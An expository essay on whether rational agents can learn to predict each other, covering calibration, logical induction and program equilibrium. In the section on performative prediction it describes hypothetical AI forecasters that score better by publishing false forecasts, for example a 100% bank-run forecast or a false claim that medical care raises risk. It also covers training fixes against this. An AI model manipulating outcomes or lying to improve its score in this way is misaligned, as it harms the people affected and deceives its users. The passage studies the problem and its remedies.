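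Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, ending on heads. A predicts tails, and so plays tails to win the milkshake. But if B also predicts well, she foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. As in ordinary matching pennies, both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to randomize.

A payoff maximizer randomizes only when indifferent between its options. Suppose B values buying a cone at −1.1, eating chips at 0.9, drinking a coke at 1.2 and buying a milkshake at −1.3. If she expects A to play heads with probability p, playing heads has an expected value of 0.9 − 2p for her, and playing tails 2.5p − 1.3. These are equal only when p is exactly 22/45, or about 48.9%, and at 48.8% she strictly prefers heads.

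Nothing forces B's forecast to equal her tie point, the number that would leave her indifferent. Because A can't see B's tastes, A can't act on them, and B's forecast of A after a given history should be the same whatever her tastes are. After ten days there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million, so she can have at most about a million different forecasts for day eleven. Over the whole game, her possible forecasts still form a list that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. If her tastes are random draws from a continuous range, the probability that her tie point is on that list is zero. She is therefore never indifferent, and neither is A, so every day at least one of them predicts badly.

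Foster and Young credit Jordan with this argument, which he used in 1993 to show that short-sighted players can't learn mixed equilibria.

### The theorem for patient players

In the general model, each payoff is the payoff of some basic game plus a small random error, drawn once before the first round from a continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2. Everyone knows the distribution, but each player learns only the errors in their own payoffs. The basic game is a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which both players give every action a positive probability in every equilibrium. The players can be arbitrarily patient, but they must discount the future at least slightly.

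Foster and Young judge forecasts by a lenient test. In each round, they square the difference between a player's forecast and the opponent's actual probabilities of choosing each action. A player learns to predict if the average of these squares goes to zero as the rounds go by. A forecaster who is badly wrong only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on still passes, because those rounds become ever rarer. A forecaster who keeps forecasting 50% when the opponent doesn't randomize fails, because the squared difference is 0.25 every time.

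They prove that if λ is small enough, then for almost all draws of the errors it is certain that someone never learns to predict, and that play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. Patience complicates the proof, because patient players might use elaborate conditional plans that are predictable for a while. In matching pennies, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose both players did learn to predict. Then at some point both would almost certainly forecast well for many rounds in a row.
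2. Each player can secure about 0 by tossing a coin from then on. With accurate forecasts, the two players' expected payoffs add up to about 0, so neither can expect much more than 0.
3. If the matcher were nearly sure to play heads in the next round, the mismatcher would foresee it, win 1 and toss coins afterwards, which is worth clearly more than 0. So the matcher must randomize, and by the same argument both players must randomize in every round of the stretch.
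4. A player who randomizes throughout is indifferent between playing heads in all of these rounds and playing tails in all of them. If the stretch is long enough, any increase in its payoffs for heads breaks the tie. At most one value of those payoffs fits each history, and the probability of drawing such a value is zero.

A corollary covers every finite game with normally distributed errors, but it shows only that the agents have some positive probability of failing to learn to predict each other. Normal errors have no maximum size, so they can by chance turn any game into one like matching pennies. For the two drivers, this chance is negligible if the errors are usually small.

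### Right about the average opponent

This result seems to contradict Harsanyi's, in which small private bonuses made a 50/50 prediction correct. Both add a continuous, private disturbance to the payoffs, but Harsanyi's players predict each other correctly and Foster and Young's don't.

The difference is in what counts as a correct prediction. Harsanyi's equilibrium requires only that the mismatcher's forecast be right on average over all the matchers it might face. Foster and Young compare the forecast with the strategy of the particular matcher it is playing, whose bonus already determines its action.

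In a single game the distinction has no practical effect. In a repeated game with fixed bonuses, the two standards would agree if the mismatcher could work out the bonus from the record, but a simplified example shows why it may not be able to. Write the matcher's bonus as an endless string of binary digits, and let the matcher play heads in round t if digit t is 1. After twenty rounds, a mismatcher who knows this rule has learned twenty digits but still cannot predict the twenty-first. Its 50% forecast is exactly right across all the matchers whose bonuses fit the record, but off by one half for the one it is playing. *Belief Learning* describes the general case similarly, with each player continuing to learn about the other's payoffs but never learning enough to determine the other's next move.

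The conflict between rationality and prediction would disappear if chance drew a new bonus every round, because the matcher's next move would not be determined until the new draw. It also disappears if each possible set of payoffs has positive probability. In that case, players who learn to predict do so for the opponent they actually face, and their actual play in matching pennies approaches 50/50. A bonus stored in 64 bits has at most 64 binary digits, and once the matcher has used them all, it must randomize or become predictable.

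Foster and Young's theorem is therefore less pessimistic than its title suggests. A forecaster who is right on average over the possible opponents may have used all the information in the history. It still doesn't know its opponent's payoffs, and it can't learn them from observed actions alone.

### How a shared oracle avoids both results

Wyeth and colleagues claim to have solved the grain-of-truth problem in full. Their set contains every strategy that a program can carry out using one particular reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The set includes all ordinary computable strategies, as well as a strategy that is in effect a mixture of the whole set, with some weight on every member. Each player uses this mixture as its prior for forecasting the others. The oracle can compute a best response to that forecast, and the response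 is also in the set, so each player's prior contains a grain of truth.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that in any computable repeated game, these players eventually play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. The theorem gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

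Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the set because the set violates purity. If all the programs that use the oracle are numbered, a strategy can ask the oracle in round t whether program t is more likely than not to play heads, then do the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the set is some program on the list, say number 500, and in round 500 it picks an action that this contrary strategy never takes. So no deterministic strategy in the set can choose an action the contrary strategy might take in every round, and Nachbar's proof fails at the step that replaces a randomizing strategy with a deterministic one. If an agent used a deterministic best response from outside the set, perhaps because it always broke ties in favour of heads, the others might not be able to learn to predict it.

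The reply to Foster and Young concerns exact ties. The set of programs is countable, so it excludes payoffs drawn from a continuous range, almost all of which no program can compute. Some programs in the mixture also never finish, and the oracle sets the probabilities assigned to them. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this lets the oracle shift the forecasts enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value. In Foster and Young's model, by contrast, nothing adjusts a player's forecast to the point where the two choices tie.

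The reply is correct, but it holds only if the players' payoffs are computable and all the players share one oracle, which no ordinary program can fully replace.

Both impossibility results still hold outside these assumptions. Nachbar's covers ordinary programs with random number generators, so randomness alone doesn't solve the problem, though the answers of a shared oracle do. Nachbar had concluded that learnable and consistent beliefs must have a kind of equilibrium assumption built into them. A shared oracle fits that description well, because it selects one consistent set of predictions for everybody before play starts. The two sides therefore disagree less than it appears. Rational agents can learn to predict each other if something has already coordinated what they consider possible, and neither side has shown that they can always do so without that coordination.

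Wyeth and colleagues also prove a theorem for agents that don't know what game they are in, or even that other agents exist. If the agents again share an oracle and use Thompson sampling, then in any computable game the probability that each agent's strategy is close to a best response approaches 1. An agent using Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, weighted by current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Agents that simply maximize their expected payoff can fail in this setting because they may consider it too dangerous to try things out.

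Accurate prediction doesn't have to lead to a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the beliefs of their self-predicting agents contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, in which twins may cooperate.

### Learners that are almost rational

Foster and Young's proof depends on perfect rationality, because only a perfect maximizer needs an exact tie before it will randomize. *Belief Learning* reports that when players only approximately maximize, a version of fictitious play converges to approximate equilibrium in every game where one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who forecasts 50.1% heads then plays heads only slightly more than half the time, so an opponent's forecast near one half is nearly correct. The players still falsely believe that they face a coin of fixed bias, and their beliefs are still inconsistent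 under Nachbar's theorem, but this no longer prevents them from predicting each other.

Foster and Young also gave a positive result in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). Each player holds a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, plays a nearly best response to it, and regularly tests it against the opponent's recent actions. If the hypothesis fails, the player adopts a new one. When the players' hypotheses are far from consistent, at least one soon fails and the search continues. Once they are close to consistent, they usually pass, so the players keep them for a long time, until an unlucky run of actions makes someone reject a good hypothesis. Play is therefore close to equilibrium most of the time, though it never settles permanently.

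These players need no grain of truth and no shared oracle. But they aren't Bayesian, since they can drop a hypothesis and adopt one their earlier beliefs excluded. The search could also be very slow. If two players each choose at random among 100 hypotheses and only one pair is consistent, they will need about 10,000 joint attempts on average. Five players with only one consistent combination will need about ten billion.

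An Alignment Forum post, *fixed points in mortal population games*, suggests letting agents hold incomplete models of each other. In this approach, known as infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some features of an opponent and leave the rest open. The agent then plans for the worst case among the remaining possibilities. This lets an agent have a true hypothesis without having thought of the opponent's exact strategy.

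In the most recent theoretical work, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) tries to extend these results to language models. Kang treats a language model as an agent that draws a hypothesis about its opponent at random from its current beliefs and responds to that hypothesis, much as in Thompson sampling. This is meant to be more realistic than exact maximization, because models choose their outputs partly at random and often act inconsistently with the probabilities they state. Kang proves that such agents eventually come close to playing an equilibrium of the repeated game. If they predict only the opponent's next move and respond round by round, they reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, but they can't be expected to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. Simulations of five repeated games between copies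 of Qwen 3.5-27B matched these predictions.

Kang assumes a grain of truth, an assumption that is probably easier to defend for copies of one model than for agents from rival developers. The proof also applies only to games that pass Norman's test for at least one player. It covers the prisoner's dilemma and the two drivers, but not matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, the games in which a rational agent most needs its opponent to predict it badly.

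## The view that forecasts need only be calibrated

Foster and Young judged forecasts by comparing them with the opponent's actual probabilities. Calibration is a weaker standard, based only on the forecaster's record. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30% of the events it gives a probability of 30% happen, and likewise for every other probability. An agent could meet this standard without knowing the other agent's strategy or payoffs, so calibration may be achievable where correct prediction is not.

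### An opponent that reads the forecast

Dawid proved that a forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule always expects to be well calibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that any such forecaster can be wrong about this. In his example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most 1/2, the chance of rain is x + 1/2, and if x is higher, the chance is 1 − x. No forecast equals the chance of rain it produces. For example, a forecast of 30% makes the chance 80%, and a forecast of 70% makes it 30%.

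Dawid gave a simpler rule the same year, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Suppose that after t days, h of them rainy, a forecaster announces a probability of rain of (h + 1)/(t + 2), learning as the players in fictitious play did.

| Day | Forecast of rain | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | dry |
| 2 | 33% | rain |
| 3 | 50% | dry |
| 4 | 40% | rain |
| 5 | 50% | dry |
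| 6 | 43% | rain |

The pattern continues forever. It never rains when the forecast is 50%, and it always rains when the forecast is lower.

No deterministic forecaster can do better against this weather. Every forecast of 50% or more is followed by a dry day and every lower forecast by a rainy one, so each is off by at least 50 percentage points. The opponent doesn't have to hear the forecast, because it can calculate the forecast from the forecaster's rule and the past record. A mismatcher who can work out the matcher's forecast does the same, showing heads exactly when the matcher thinks heads is less likely than tails.

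### Hiding the last digit

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that the forecaster can be calibrated in the long run if it draws each day's forecast at random from several candidates. The opponent may know the method, the record and the probability of each candidate, but it must choose the weather before it learns which forecast was drawn.

In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof that some randomized forecasting method keeps calibration error low against every opponent. They treat forecasting as a game in which the forecaster tries to keep the error low and the opponent, who chooses the weather, tries to raise it. Suppose the opponent had to reveal its strategy first, including the probabilities behind any random choices. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day and announce it to the nearest percentage point, and over many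 days its forecasts would be well calibrated. By the minimax theorem, a player who can do well after seeing the opponent's mixed strategy can do equally well by choosing its own mixed strategy first, so the forecaster doesn't need to see the opponent's strategy.

The proof doesn't provide a practical method. With only ten days and forecasts in steps of 10 percentage points, the forecaster has 11¹⁰²³ deterministic strategies to mix, a number with more than a thousand digits.

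Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, shows that a much simpler method also works. It randomizes only between two nearly equal forecasts, so that the randomization "only hides the last digit". Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, simplify the method further for events that either happen or don't, such as rain. Their forecaster uses a fixed grid of forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, ..., 100%, and records how often it rained after each one. If some forecast's record is exactly right so far, the forecaster uses that forecast again. Otherwise 0% has been too low and 100% too high, so by the crossing argument used for election forecasts, some forecast that has been too low is directly below one that has been too high. The forecaster picks one of these two at random.

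Suppose it has rained on 50% of the days with a forecast of 40%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 50%. The first forecast was 10 points too low and the second 20 points too high. The forecaster now announces 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3, so the two past errors average to zero. Rain would improve the record of the 50% forecast and worsen that of the 40% forecast, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the two effects almost cancel whether or not it rains. Foster and Hart call this forecast hedging. They prove that the average error in the long run is at most half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, which is 5 points when forecasts are 10 points apart and half a point when they are 1 point apart.

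A forecaster can take a long time to reach the guaranteed calibration. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that in general calibration error shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of days, so halving it takes four times as many days. They also show that a forecaster does not need randomness if it can announce a narrow interval instead of a single number.

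The forecaster needs to keep only its random draw private. In the example, the opponent may know that the forecast will be 40% or 50%, and even the odds of each. But an opponent that can reproduce the draw knows the forecast in advance and can choose the outcome to contradict it, as Dawid's weather does.

### A smoother test

The forecaster in the table failed partly because the test is so strict. By day 1,000, it announces 50% before dry days and about 49.95% before rainy ones. Ordinary calibration scores these as separate forecasts, and each is badly wrong. But someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would treat them as the same forecast, and together they are calibrated, since it rains half the time.

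Foster and Hart therefore propose continuous calibration, which pools the records of nearby forecasts. Each forecast counts partly towards several overlapping groups, and its share in each group changes gradually as the forecast changes. The forecaster in the table passes this test with Dawid's weather but might fail it with other weather.

Under continuous calibration, some deterministic method succeeds against every opponent. The pooled past error is a continuous function of the forecast, so the forecaster can look for a forecast that makes it zero. If there is none, the forecaster announces 100% if past forecasts have been too low everywhere, or 0% if they have been too high everywhere. In either case, the amount that the next day's weather can add to the pooled errors becomes negligible over time. When there are more than two possible outcomes, Foster and Hart use Brouwer's fixed-point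 theorem to find the forecast, whereas their randomized method uses the minimax theorem to find the odds.

*Defensive forecasting* reaches a similar result using a hypothetical gambler who bets against the forecasts. If the gambler's stake changes continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can always name a probability at which the gambler makes no money, whatever happens. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that the randomized method follows from this deterministic one if we smooth the gambler's bets.

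The deterministic method has a practical advantage for agents that watch each other. Its guarantee holds even if the opponent learns the forecast before acting, a property Foster and Hart call leakiness.

### What calibrated forecasts do in games

*Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) shows that if two players meet repeatedly, and each makes calibrated forecasts of the other's actions and plays a best response to them, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the players' joint actions in which a player who learns only its own action has no reason to change it. For example, if two oncoming drivers both keep left on even days and both keep right on odd days, the resulting frequencies form a correlated equilibrium. In matching pennies, the only correlated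 equilibrium makes all four pairs of faces equally likely. The theorem concerns averages over time, so it doesn't guarantee that the players are close to equilibrium in any particular round.

Calibration also protects an agent's payoffs. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that forecasts are calibrated exactly when an agent that best responds to them ends up with no regret, for any bounded payoffs. Regret is how much more the agent would have averaged, across all the rounds with a given forecast, by playing the best single action for those rounds. Suppose the matcher forecasts a 50% chance of heads in many rounds and breaks the tie by playing tails, but the mismatcher plays heads in 55% of them. The matcher averages −0.1 in those rounds and would have averaged 0.1 with heads, so a forecasting error of 5 points leads to a regret of 0.2 per round. The regret shrinks to zero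 as the error does.

If forecasts need only be calibrated, the forecaster doesn't need to know what its users want. A traveller who packs an umbrella at a 20% chance of rain and one who waits for 99% can rely on the same forecast.

Continuous calibration gives a stronger result in games. In Foster and Hart's 2022 paper, all players use the same deterministic method to forecast everyone's mixed strategies. Each player then responds with a strategy that is nearly a best response and changes continuously with the forecast. Foster and Hart prove that in almost every round, the players' strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium.

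Players always respond to a given forecast in the same way. If their response clearly differed from the forecast, that forecast and those close to it would be consistently wrong, so a calibrated forecaster can use them only in a vanishing share of rounds. The remaining forecasts nearly come true when the players act on them, which makes them approximate fixed points of the players' responses.

This is consistent with Foster and Young's impossibility theorem because the players only approximately maximize their payoffs. Matching pennies still requires randomness. The forecasts are deterministic, but they lead to strategies close to fair coin tosses, and each player has to toss its own coin in private. The common forecast plays much the same role as a shared reflective oracle, since both drivers learn from it which side to expect. It requires less of the players, though, because an ordinary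 program can supply it and no player has to know another's payoffs.

### Sentences about their own price

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that handles a mathematical version of Dawid's weather. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about what programs will output and about the algorithm's own probabilities. Each probability is like the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient (polynomial-time) trading strategy can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

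For each day n, we can construct a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Every price is then wrong in a sense, because a share pays $1 if the price is below 80 cents and nothing otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n prices of these sentences approach 80 cents as n grows.

If the price kept settling at 70 cents, traders would buy shares sure to pay $1, and if it kept settling at 90 cents, they would sell shares sure to pay nothing. The algorithm requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader can't buy at 79.999 cents and switch to selling at 80. Each trader has some price at which it stops buying, and the market can settle there. Over time the price comes so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80 it will fall on. The fraction of these sentences that turn out true also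 keeps returning to about 80%.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to being questioned by a friend who has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, your probability rises above 80% and the claim becomes false, but if you become confident that you won't, your probability falls below 80% and the claim becomes true. You would end up so close to 80% that you couldn't tell what the scanner would show.

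This is a hedged belief without randomized action. The algorithm is deterministic, and each sentence is definitely true or false. The 80% reflects what traders with limited computing power can work out, and anyone able to calculate the price to enough decimal places could win every bet. The hedge therefore protects an agent only from opponents without enough computing power to reproduce its calculations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", since it wastes computing power and its guarantees apply only in the long run.

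### A good record without knowledge

Calibration is a weak requirement. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who announces 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but has missed an obvious pattern. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that calibration is the wrong test of expertise. They prefer the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a refinement score, which measures how much the weather varied among days with the same forecast.

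| Forecasts on rainy and dry days | Calibration error | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster in the middle row is badly calibrated but much more useful than the one in the bottom row. Against a mismatcher who alternates between heads and tails, a matcher using the middle row's forecasts would win every round, while a matcher who always expects 50/50 and tosses a coin would only break even.

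A stricter test could check the forecasts separately on even days, on days after rain, and so on. But Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey reports that a randomizing forecaster can simultaneously pass every check that a program could carry out. The survey also describes Alvaro Sandroni's theorem about tests that end after a fixed number of days. If such a test nearly always passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can nearly always pass it too. An agent's good record therefore does not prove that it understands its opponent.

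Good forecasts can also be badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a billion sentences that are all true if one far-off digit of π is even and all false otherwise. Someone who can't compute the digit should give each sentence a probability of 50%, but the share that are true will be either 0% or 100%.

A forecaster can become calibrated without discarding what it knows. Foster and Hart's method, calibeating, replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the middle row, after each forecast's first use, 75% becomes 100% and 25% becomes 0%. They prove that, in the long run, this improves any forecaster's Brier score by at least the forecaster's calibration error, whatever the weather. They caution in their 2026 paper that an improvement in the Brier score may not carry over to other reasonable scores unless the method also tracks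 how the old and new forecasts overlap.

The objection is right about alternating rain, but it fails for Dawid's weather because a forecast near 50% is the best available there. You can't tell from calibration alone whether an opponent is unpredictable or has a pattern the agent missed, which is a good reason to score agents on accuracy as well.

### Forecasters that influence the outcome

Scoring forecasts on accuracy causes a new problem when the forecast affects the outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, but only if the report doesn't change what happens. Machine-learning researchers call forecasting that does change what happens "performative prediction".

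Suppose an AI system publishes a probability p that a bank's depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and the forecast alarms them, which makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 60% is the fixed point, since it produces a true probability of 60%. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecast of 100% produces a true probability of 80%, and its expected score is 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.2. The false forecast gets the better score because it makes the outcome easier to predict. A system that chose forecasts to optimize its score would therefore publish a forecast of 100% and make a bank run more likely.

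In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study training methods that remove this incentive. A training algorithm uses gradients, which measure how a small change to the system would change its score. A stop-gradient makes the algorithm treat the true probability as given, so it adjusts the forecast towards the outcome without accounting for the forecast's effect on the outcome. In the bank example, if the system starts with a forecast of 100%, runs happen 80% of the time, so the forecast moves down. At 80%, runs happen 70% of the time, so the forecast keeps moving down until it settles at 60%.

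Ordinary training on observed outcomes already works this way. But reinforcement learning, which tries different forecasts and reinforces those that scored well, would lead back to 100%. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that developers can undo a stop-gradient by accident, for example by comparing several training methods and keeping the one with the best total score. If there are several fixed points, nothing ensures that the system settles on a harmless one.

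Some situations have no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast up to 70% is too low, and any higher forecast is too high. Training with a stop-gradient would make the forecast move back and forth across 70%. A system that optimized its score would announce exactly 70%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.13, and these patients would get no extra care.

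Calibration doesn't solve this either. A continuously calibrated forecaster would keep its forecasts close to 70%, just above it for some patients and just below it for others. The pooled death rate would be 70% only if about five in seven patients went without the care that could save them.

A single forecaster still has a reason to lie if the hospital instead asks for two forecasts, one of the risk if it gives extra care and one of the risk if it doesn't, and chooses the option with the lower risk. If the forecaster is honest about both, the hospital gives the care and the expected score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely claims that care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds care and the expected score improves to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

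Hudson proposes asking two forecasters and scoring each on how much more accurate it is than the other. A forecaster then no longer benefits from making the outcome more predictable, because any gain in one's score is a loss in the other's. If one lies about the care, the other can report the true 20%. The hospital acts on the more favourable report and gives the care, and the honest forecaster scores higher. Hudson proves that it is an equilibrium for both to be honest, that the hospital picks the best option in every equilibrium, and that only zero-sum scoring of this kind achieves this. The forecasters are in pure competition, as in matching pennies, but neither has to randomize, because an honest forecaster loses nothing when its rival predicts its report.

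The main theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption when the outcome depends on another agent's reasoning. In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, zero-sum training made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

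## The view that agents can read each other's code instead

A program's action follows from its code, its input and any random draws it makes, so an agent that can read another agent's code may be able to work out what the other will do instead of estimating it from past behaviour. If both agents can do this, neither needs to randomize or hedge. But if each program simply runs the other, neither finishes, so supporters of this view have looked for better ways to use the code.

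### Programs that recognize their copies

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, described a simple prisoner's dilemma to Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Each of two players either takes $1 (defects) or gives the other player $3 (cooperates). Each gets $1 if both defect and $3 if both cooperate.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let players submit programs that can read each other's code before acting. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so no player can gain by submitting a different one. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $3. A player who submits a different program gets at most $1, because the other player's program then defects.

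This program only compares two texts, so it avoids endless simulation but also does not reason about its twin. In the embedded equilibria of Meulemans and colleagues, by contrast, twins cooperate without seeing any code because each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.

Tennenholtz extended the idea to every finite game. A player's threat point is the most it can expect when all the others try to keep its payoff down, which is $1 in the prisoner's dilemma. He proved that players can reach a set of average payoffs in a program equilibrium exactly when some strategies produce those payoffs and no player gets less than its threat point. The programs follow the agreed strategies if all their code matches, and otherwise punish whoever submitted something different.

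Tennenholtz's general program also checks which player it is acting for, so identical programs can take different actions. The two robots at the narrow door could both run the program "robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits" and get through every time without tossing a coin.

The theorem also permits unfair outcomes. One player might always give while the other gives only 60% of the time, so that the first averages $1.80 and the second $3.40. The player who always gives has no reason to switch programs, because any other program would earn it at most $1. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about such theorems, since they allow so many bad equilibria.

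The more immediate problem is that exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one comment differs between two otherwise identical programs, they no longer match and defect against each other. Looser text checks are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

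### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program whose choice depends on what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. The program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Its proofs start from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which are also enough to reason about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

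When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that they cooperate. For any statement P, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. This is surprising because it means the axioms prove that sentence only for statements they can prove anyway, not for every P.

Let X be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates" and Y the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates".

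1. By the two programs' code, FairBot 1 cooperates if Y is provable, and FairBot 2 cooperates if X is provable.
2. Suppose "X and Y" is provable. Then X is provable and Y is provable.
3. By step 1, both programs then cooperate, so "X and Y" is true.
4. The axioms are strong enough to carry out steps 1 to 3. They therefore prove "if 'X and Y' is provable, then 'X and Y' is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "X and Y". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

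Neither program runs the other, so the search doesn't loop endlessly. A short proof can establish what the other program's search will find without repeating that search. The programs also don't need similar code, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate.

The outcome depends on what the programs search for. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels here. If each program defected when it found a proof that the other defects, and cooperated otherwise, the same five steps would show that both defect. A FairBot's search therefore determines which of several consistent predictions holds, as a shared reflective oracle did earlier.

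FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could get $4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against an unconditional defector.

PrudentBot needs an extra axiom to recognize a FairBot. FairBot defects against a defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, so PrudentBot has to prove that a statement is unprovable. Inconsistent axioms would prove every statement, so proving that any statement is unprovable also proves that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. PrudentBot therefore assumes, for this one check, that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

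### Matching pennies by proof

The same obstacle decides what happens in matching pennies. Let A be the matcher and B the mismatcher, and give them natural rules:

- A plays heads if it can prove that B plays heads, and otherwise plays tails.
- B plays tails if it can prove that A plays heads, and otherwise plays heads.

We assume again that the axioms prove only true statements.

1. B plays heads only if its search fails. To prove that B plays heads, A would have to prove that some statement is unprovable, which the axioms can't do. A's search therefore fails, and A plays tails.
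2. A proof that A plays heads would be a proof of something false, so no such proof exists. B's search also fails, and B plays heads.

The coins differ, so B wins. Both actions are deterministic. Barasz and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem for provability logic to prove that programs of this kind always have well-defined actions against each other. Each program searches for a proof, finds none and plays its default action. Neither makes a prediction, so the result is consistent with the earlier table, in which every pair of certain predictions failed.

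Stronger axioms wouldn't help A. If A found a proof that B plays heads, A would play heads. B could confirm this by checking A's finished search step by step, and would then play tails, so A's proof would have been wrong.

B wins because of its default move, not because it predicts better. Suppose B's designer had made tails the default, so that B plays heads only if it can prove that A plays tails. Both searches would again fail, both programs would play tails, and A would win. The designers are therefore playing matching pennies with the defaults, and whichever of them sees the other's program first and can still change their own will win.

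Bad defaults can also hurt the two drivers. If each program keeps left when it finds a proof that the other keeps left, and otherwise keeps right, both keep left. But suppose the first program looks for a proof that the second keeps left and defaults to right, while the second looks for a proof that the first keeps right and defaults to left. Each would have to prove that the other's search fails, so neither succeeds. Both programs then follow their defaults, and the drivers block each other.

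It is also impossible in general to check whether a proof exists, so a real program has to stop searching at some point. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, reports that Andrew Critch solved this problem in 2019 by showing that FairBots still cooperate if they consider only proofs up to some sufficient length, such as a million characters. A harder practical problem is that people can rarely prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do.

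### Simulations that stop at random

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that needs no proofs. Like the earlier programs that skip the simulation 1% of the time, it skips the simulation with a small probability ε, in which case it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

When two such programs are paired, the chain of simulations gets past n programs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Let D be the average number of programs in the chain, counting the original. One program always runs, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain with the same average length, so D = 1 + (1 − ε)D, which gives D = 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, the average is 100, and only about one chain in 23,000 is longer than 1,000.

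The last program in the chain cooperates, the one above it copies that action, and so on up to the top. Both players therefore cooperate every time, whatever the random draws. Here randomness serves only to end the calculation, not to hide the action, which is completely predictable. (The draws should still be private, since an opponent who knew when the program would cooperate outright could defect on just those occasions.)

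Always defecting against this program earns less on average than cooperating whenever ε is below 2/3. The defector gets $4 with probability ε and $1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε dollars, while cooperating earns $3. At ε = 0.01, the defector averages $1.03.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. His 2022 note shows that the program also cooperates with FairBot, and with a version of PrudentBot that tolerates the program's small chance of cooperating with a defector. The original exact-match program cooperates with none of them. Programs whose designers chose different methods can therefore still cooperate, which makes them far more useful than the exact-match program.

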